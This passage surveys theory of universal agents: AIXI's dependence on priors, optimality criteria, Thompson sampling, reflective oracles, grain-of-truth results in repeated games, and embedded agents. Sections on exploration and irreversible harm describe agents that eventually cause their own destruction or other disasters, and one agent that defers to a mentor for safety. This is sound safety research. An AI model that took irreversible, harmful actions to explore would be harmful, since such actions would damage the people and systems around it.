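In a second paper from 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how to use this effect to make AIXI follow almost any policy. The construction starts with any computable deterministic policy π, such as "always do nothing". Each environment ν on AIXI's list gets a modified version that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives the original mixture a weight of 0.01 and the modified versions a total weight of 0.99.

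While the agent follows π, the original and hostile versions make the same forecasts, so their total weights stay at 0.01 and 0.99. Deviating has a value of at most 0.01, because it earns no reward in the hostile versions. The agent therefore follows π as long as π's value under the original mixture is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, which the agent could refute only by deviating from π.

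The new mixture predicts nearly as well as the old one, since by dominance its total log loss is at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher. A change of reference machine that adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss can therefore change an agent's behaviour completely. Leike concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

He illustrates this with an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. If π is right about every third bit, its average reward is 1/3, well above 0.01. AIXI with this dogmatic prior then predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than a coin toss, even if its mixture forecasts the sequence perfectly. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem. When π is about to guess wrong, the agent expects almost no reward from following it, so it has little to lose by deviating.

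If the agent ignores all rewards after some fixed step m, an even simpler prior makes every policy optimal. The reference machine reads random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions, so every action has the same distribution of consequences.

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only policies whose claimed values have a short proof of correctness. Leike constructs a reference machine on which AIXItl never finds such a policy. The machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside each program it runs, and would output an impossibly high value if it found a contradiction. A proof that some policy's claims are correct would therefore also prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no such proof exists.

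### Standards that every policy meets, or none

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose some rival seems to beat a policy π in this sense. There must be a history after which π is more likely than the rival to take some action α. We can then define a computable environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes α and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the rival. The argument works for any π, so a policy that always does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

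AIXI is also said to be optimal in its average performance over environments, but that average depends on the reference machine. AIXI has the highest possible average by construction on the machine that defines its prior, but on another machine its average can be arbitrarily close to zero while other policies come close to 1. Hutter had written that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike replies that it is optimal only relative to the chosen prior.

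The criterion of sublinear regret does not depend on a prior, but no agent can guarantee meeting it in every environment. In some environments, the first button an agent presses fixes its reward at every step. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 per step and the right button gives 0. In another, the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses left first loses n units of reward over n steps in the second environment, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin loses n/2 on average in both.

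### Acting optimally in the end

Asymptotic optimality asks for less. An agent has this property if the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it ignores opportunities that the agent has already destroyed. The gap can vanish in several senses:

- Strong asymptotic optimality means that it tends to zero with probability 1.
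- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires only that its expected value tends to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality means that, with probability 1, its average over all steps so far tends to zero.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and his result applies to every Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, whatever its prior. In the proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The other sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer with each visit, so that entering it at step t gives the agent a value of at most 1/t.

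Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its forecasts for its own policy become accurate, so just before a late trip it would expect almost no reward. But the environment is deterministic and always agrees with the data, so its weight in the agent's mixture never falls below its initial value w. The agent could earn 1/2 in this environment by staying out of the corridor, so the best policy has a value of at least w/2 under the mixture. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose that policy over one with almost no expected reward, so it must eventually stop entering the corridor.

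A second environment can behave identically until then but afterwards give a reward of 1 per step at the end of the corridor. The agent never finds this reward and stays at 1/2 when it could get 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring forever, because something valuable may appear at any time. It must also explore for an entire effective horizon at a time, since a reward may come only after a long sequence of actions. Occasional random actions are not enough. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t in step t may never learn about an effect that occurs only once every 2^t steps.

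Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a deterministic policy can't even be weakly asymptotically optimal, because each exploration takes up a fixed share of the time elapsed so far.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, and otherwise acts as AIXI would. Another agent, Inq, chooses at random whether to explore, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq meets the strongest standard when its horizon is bounded, but leaves open whether any agent can meet it with an unbounded horizon.

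| Agent | Asymptotic optimality in all computable environments | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and other purely Bayesian agents | None | Any |
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

Leike also links asymptotic optimality to regret. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and regain the value it would otherwise have had, minus a shortfall that tends to zero over time. In recoverable environments, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if its discounting is regular and its horizon grows more slowly than time. The environment in the two-button example is not recoverable.

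### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for choosing between treatments or, in the usual illustration, slot machines. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between its value and the best value tends to zero in every environment on any countable list. (Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe it as weakly optimal, a property that Leike left open.)

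The reason is clearest when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it tries the policy that looks best there, receives less than predicted and discards the environment. If it draws one that predicts too little, acting on it may not reveal the error. But the agent still draws the true environment from time to time, and the higher rewards it then receives rule out the environment that predicted too little.

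In the example with actions A and B, each draw by Thompson sampling has a 0.05 probability of selecting the environment in which B pays 1. The weights do not change while it chooses A, so the probability that it has not tried B after 100 draws is only 0.6%, and it will certainly try B eventually. If B is a trap, the agent receives nothing from then on. Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal in this case, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

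Exploration can greatly reduce reward even without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.999 per step, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which machine pays 1. Over 100 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and earns 0.1 less than the best machine would have paid. Thompson sampling tries the other machines one by one until it finds the best, and earns about 50 less on average.

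### Exploration and irreversible harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. They are most interested in the event "the agent gets destroyed". They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because a person or an autopilot that couldn't do so would have lost most of its normal abilities.

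The theorem assumes that the agent's value cannot approach its maximum of 1, since an agent sure of near-maximal reward forever would have nothing to gain from exploring. Cohen and colleagues show that without such a guarantee, an agent that must do well in every computable environment has to try everything infinitely often, because any untried course of action might lead to something better.

Suppose the agent repeatedly encounters a recognizable kind of situation in which some computable course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying it within a fixed number of steps. Unless such situations stop arising, the agent will try that course infinitely often and be destroyed with probability 1. After 500 independent attempts, its chance of survival is below 0.7%. Leike stated the dilemma informally in 2016, in words he credits to Toby Ord: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it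 is not asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. The theorem holds for any event, so it applies whether destruction means that all later rewards are zero or that actions no longer have any effect. It does not establish when the destruction happens, and it does not apply to agents without a guarantee of asymptotic optimality, such as AIXI.

Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every situation from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Methods that assume a bell curve often fail only slightly when the noise does not follow one, but an agent designed for a world without permanent mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

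### Leaving exploration to a mentor

One proposed agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor, such as a person, choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent's own choices more cautious. Their agent selects candidate environments in order of weight, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the selected environments.

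Suppose the example's weights are reversed, so that B gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.9 and 0 forever with probability 0.1. AIXI tries B, which now has a value of 0.9. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps both environments and stays with A, because A's worst case is 0.1 and B's is 0. With β = 0.8, it keeps only the favourable environment and tries B.

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

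Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's value approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that requests for help become vanishingly rare. They also prove a safety guarantee for any event in a chosen complexity class. With a suitable list of environments and a high enough β, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never cause the event if it has not happened before, though the mentor still may. The guarantee holds even if the designers cannot describe the event, which matters because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance.

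The guarantee depends on which actions the mentor chooses, not on whether the mentor can spot danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never stumble into it. Because the agent is cautious, it may never discover a policy much better than the mentor's. The agent is also intractable, like AIXI.

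### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

For a passive predictor, the probability missing from Solomonoff's semimeasure is mostly a technical nuisance. An agent has to decide what it is worth.

AIXI's usual formula adds up rewards weighted by their probabilities, so if the probabilities sum to less than 1, the missing probability contributes nothing. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that the missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0, which they interpreted as the agent's death.

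Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next rather than as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that a program that stops making predictions corresponds to a real chance of death. On their reading, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations and evaluates each policy by the distribution least favourable to it. The resulting average is called a Choquet integral.

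Their example has two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the probability goes missing each time the agent chooses it. The rewards in steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3,

because the weight and the probability of survival both halve in each step. Action 1 has a value of 1, so the agent plays safe.

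If missing probability means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The value V of always choosing action 2 then satisfies V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ × 1, which gives V = 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities, as in normalised M, and action 2 then gives a reward of 2 at every step.

The table also shows what happens when every reward is 3 units lower, so that the actions pay −2 and −1.

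| Treatment of missing probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1, rewards lowered | Action 2, rewards lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 afterwards | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Lowering all rewards equally should not change which action is better, and under the last two treatments it doesn't. Under the death reading it reverses the choice, because death's reward of 0 is now higher than any reward the agent can earn alive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter described this suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative.

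When all rewards are at least 0 and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation gives zero reward, so assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death. Wyeth and Hutter prove this equivalence and extend the worst-case approach to agents whose goals are not sums of rewards. For a broad class of such goals, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. Under the death interpretation, this is not generally possible when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be a better answer.

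## Predictors that must forecast one another

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann thinks Ben is more likely to show heads, she shows heads. If Ben forecasts this correctly, he shows tails, so Ann's forecast was wrong. The same happens with any forecast that makes one side the better choice. Both players can forecast correctly only if each shows heads with probability 1/2. Neither can then gain by changing strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

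Simulation does not help two equally matched players predict each other. If Ann and Ben each run the other's program to find its next move, Ann's program simulates Ben's program simulating Ann's, and so on, so neither program finishes.

### When one side can simulate the other

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies a repeated game of this kind between two programs. In each round, an evader produces a bit and a predictor tries to guess it. Each program bases its next move on its opponent's earlier moves. The predictor wins the round if its guess is right; otherwise the evader wins.

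For any computable time limit, Hibbard constructs a predictor that eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps to the limit. It works like Legg's short predictor with a time limit, except that it runs possible evaders and gives them its past guesses as input. Reversing this predictor's output gives an evader that eventually wins every round against any predictor that keeps to the limit. The winner needs far more computing time than its opponents because it simulates a growing list of them. Hibbard therefore describes the game as an arms race in computing resources.

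Extra resources are useless against a player that tosses a fair coin, but they can defeat one that uses pseudorandom bits.

Hibbard also ran simulations in which both players used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. The tables usually started at the same size, then grew or shrank as their owners won or lost rounds. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually obtained all the computing resources and kept them. More frequent random moves made the game stable, so that neither player could keep all the resources. These results are weak evidence about the value of extra memory, because Hibbard gives no win rates and a rule that enlarges the winner's table tends to magnify any early lead.

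### A grain of truth

A Bayesian player who cannot simulate an opponent can still list the strategies the opponent might use and learn which one fits. A strategy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The guarantees for Bayesian mixtures require the opponent's real strategy to be on the list.

Two copies of AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent built on Solomonoff's mixture, do not meet this requirement. AIXI's candidates are environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than that, so neither copy has an environment containing the other among its candidates. This problem is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*).

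A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies that the other players use. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in a game repeated forever has such beliefs, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate with probability 1. From some round on, play also closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The theorem assumes that each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and maximizes expected reward given their beliefs.

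The proof has two main steps. First, a grain of truth gives the dominance that the Blackwell-Dubins theorem needs, so each player's forecasts merge with the true probabilities of future play. Second, a player who responds optimally to nearly correct forecasts responds almost optimally to the other players' real strategies. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or that the others are Bayesian. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes the second point, correcting a claim in the 2016 paper.

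Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each candidate strategy cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property because the best response may then lie outside the class.

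### Beliefs that exclude optimal play

Beliefs that seem reasonable can easily lack a grain of truth. Suppose Ann and Ben each think the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. Both forecast with Laplace's rule and care only about the current round. A player whose forecast is exactly 1/2 shows heads. The table gives the first eight rounds.

| Round | Ann's forecast that Ben shows heads | Ann shows | Ben's forecast that Ann shows heads | Ben shows |
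|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 | Heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 | Tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 3/4 | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | 4/5 | Tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | Tails | 2/3 | Tails |
| 6 | 2/7 | Tails | 4/7 | Tails |
| 7 | 1/4 | Tails | 1/2 | Heads |
| 8 | 1/3 | Tails | 4/9 | Heads |

The history fully determines each player's action, but the opponent always forecasts it with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the long run, each player shows heads in about half of the rounds, so an observer who looked only at averages would see the equilibrium. The players' forecasts approach 1/2 and never become accurate.

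Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the problem is much more general. In many repeated games, if players optimize and their beliefs meet a diversity condition called neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

A version of the reversal argument shows why. Suppose Ann's optimal strategy σ is deterministic. If Ben's possible strategies include simple variants of Ann's, they include one that computes what σ would show and shows the opposite. If Ann can learn to forecast this strategy, she will come to expect σ to lose every round and a coin toss to win half of them, so σ was not optimal.

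Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together. The result applies to games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the alternatives and a player would gain by moving second.

| Condition | What it requires | What is possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Players learn to forecast every strategy in the class | If only optimal play must be learnable, players can learn an equilibrium in some games |
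| Caution and symmetry | The class includes simple variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped | A narrow class built around an equilibrium that the players already know |
| Purity | For every random strategy, the class has a deterministic one whose actions the random one always takes with probability above some fixed level | Classes in which some random strategies have no deterministic counterpart |
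| Consistency | Each player has a nearly best response in the class | The class of all computable strategies, which a mixture can learn but which lacks the best responses to that mixture |

The first row reflects Norman's (2022) reply to Nachbar, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. Convergence to equilibrium requires players to learn one another's optimal play, but not every strategy the others might have used. Norman shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by choosing the same action.

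### Exact ties and private payoffs

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives a different impossibility result, which places no restriction on the players' beliefs or learning rules. Before play begins, each payoff is changed by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and it then stays fixed. The players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.

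Suppose Ben cares only about the current round, and winning is worth 1.03 to him if he shows heads and 0.98 if he shows tails. A rational player randomizes only when both actions have the same expected payoff. For Ben, this happens only if his forecast gives Ann a probability of 1.03/2.01, or about 0.5124, of showing heads. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, so his forecast has at most about a million possible values. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that any of these values produces an exact tie is zero.

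The same holds after any number of rounds, so with probability 1 neither player ever randomizes. Each action is then certain, and at least one player must be forecasting badly, because if both forecast correctly, both would win, which is impossible. James Jordan used a similar argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead and might give up rewards now to learn more about an opponent. In such games, the forecast probability of some action differs substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

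The result depends on private payoffs and exact rationality. If both players know that every win is worth one dollar, they can adopt the coin-tossing equilibrium and forecast each other correctly. The argument also fails for players who accept a tiny loss, because they can randomize when two actions are nearly equal in value.

### How an oracle can answer questions about itself

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a way for programs to forecast one another without running one another. They gave every program access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a machine T outputs 1 on an input x with a probability above a threshold p. T may toss coins and query the oracle itself.

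The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. Let T be a machine that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The table shows the results of different ways of answering.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that T outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
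|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any, including random answers |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only the third row is consistent. A definite answer leads to a contradiction, as in the diagonal argument, but a random answer gives a fixed point, a probability that is still correct when T uses it. If the threshold in T's query were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

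A single oracle must meet these rules for every machine at once, and a fixed-point argument proves that such oracles exist. If a machine sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the oracle in effect divides the missing probability between them. A program can estimate another machine's probabilities by varying the threshold, and ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth.

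### Agents that belong to their own class

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a class of environments that contains its own Bayesian agents. The class consists of every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. A program can list these machines, and the oracle fills in any missing probability, so a mixture of the whole class is also in the class.

The agent's choice of action must also be computable with the oracle, even when two actions have exactly the same value. The agent therefore builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

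½ (value of heads − value of tails + 1),

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If heads has a value of 0.6 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. An environment that contains other agents of this kind is therefore in the class too, and every agent has a grain of truth.

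Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. In stage k, a program assigns approximate answers to the first k queries, each to within about 2^(−k), and checks them by running the machines for k steps. If it cannot extend its earlier answers consistently, it goes back and changes them. Each answer changes direction only finitely often, so the answers converge.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the 2016 paper as the first solution to the grain of truth problem, but say that it did not fully state or prove the case that Kalai and Lehrer considered. They supply the missing proof by constructing a strategy in the class that dominates every other strategy in it. If all players model their opponents with this strategy and maximize expected reward, their play in any computable repeated game eventually comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about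 the current round eventually choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

This class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it violates purity. One strategy in the class uses the oracle in each round t to do the opposite of what machine number t would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some machine number t, so in round t it takes an action to which the first strategy gives probability zero. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because the class is countable and does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also divide up the missing probability so that the agents' beliefs make two actions exactly equal in value.

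All of this requires the players to know the game. When they do not, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever while Ben always shows heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds, although she could win them all by always showing heads. Each player has a dogmatic prior that favours their current strategy, so neither tries anything else.

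Thompson sampling solves this problem because it keeps exploring. If all players use it over this class, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1, even in an unknown computable game. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum exactly to 1 and be computable to any precision with the oracle, since otherwise the method might fail to draw an environment. The players may still respond badly to situations that never arise.

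The most questionable assumption is that all players share one oracle. Two reflective oracles can answer the same query differently where the rules leave a choice, so agents with different oracles may again lie outside each other's classes. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

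### Predictors inside the world they forecast

AIXI chooses its actions as if from outside the environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world, and the same laws produce both its observations and its actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a direct way to account for this. Their agent, Joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so it treats its own actions as data to predict.

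Joint AIXI may fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each observation copies the action just taken. This is the same problem as the earlier sequence whose even bits repeat its odd bits, and normalizing the mixture solves it here too. This works in all deterministic environments, but nobody has settled whether it works in random ones.

Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes the failure, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to behave well. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty because its actions come from a process that it considers possible. This version still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such a theory would apply to an agent that improves itself.

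*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting one's own actions can also make cooperation rational. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent itself and the other agents. An agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent believes with probability 0.9 that its opponent is an exact copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects an independent opponent that cooperates half the time. Its own choice does not change the probability that it faces a copy. If it cooperates, its opponent cooperates with probability 0.95, so its expected reward is 2.85. If it defects, its opponent cooperates with probability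 0.05, so its expected reward is 1.2. Cooperation has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of facing a copy is above 3/7.

An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is rational. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, while evidential decision theory also considers what the action is evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential approach for agents that are part of the world they predict.

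They also prove that a Solomonoff-style prior gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble one another. Two copies of an agent with a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, so the universe with two copies starts with far more weight.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely others resemble it. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates because it expects a copy to choose as it does may never learn what would have happened if it had defected. Meulemans and colleagues again rely on reflective oracles to guarantee a grain of truth for a class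 that includes all computable universes.
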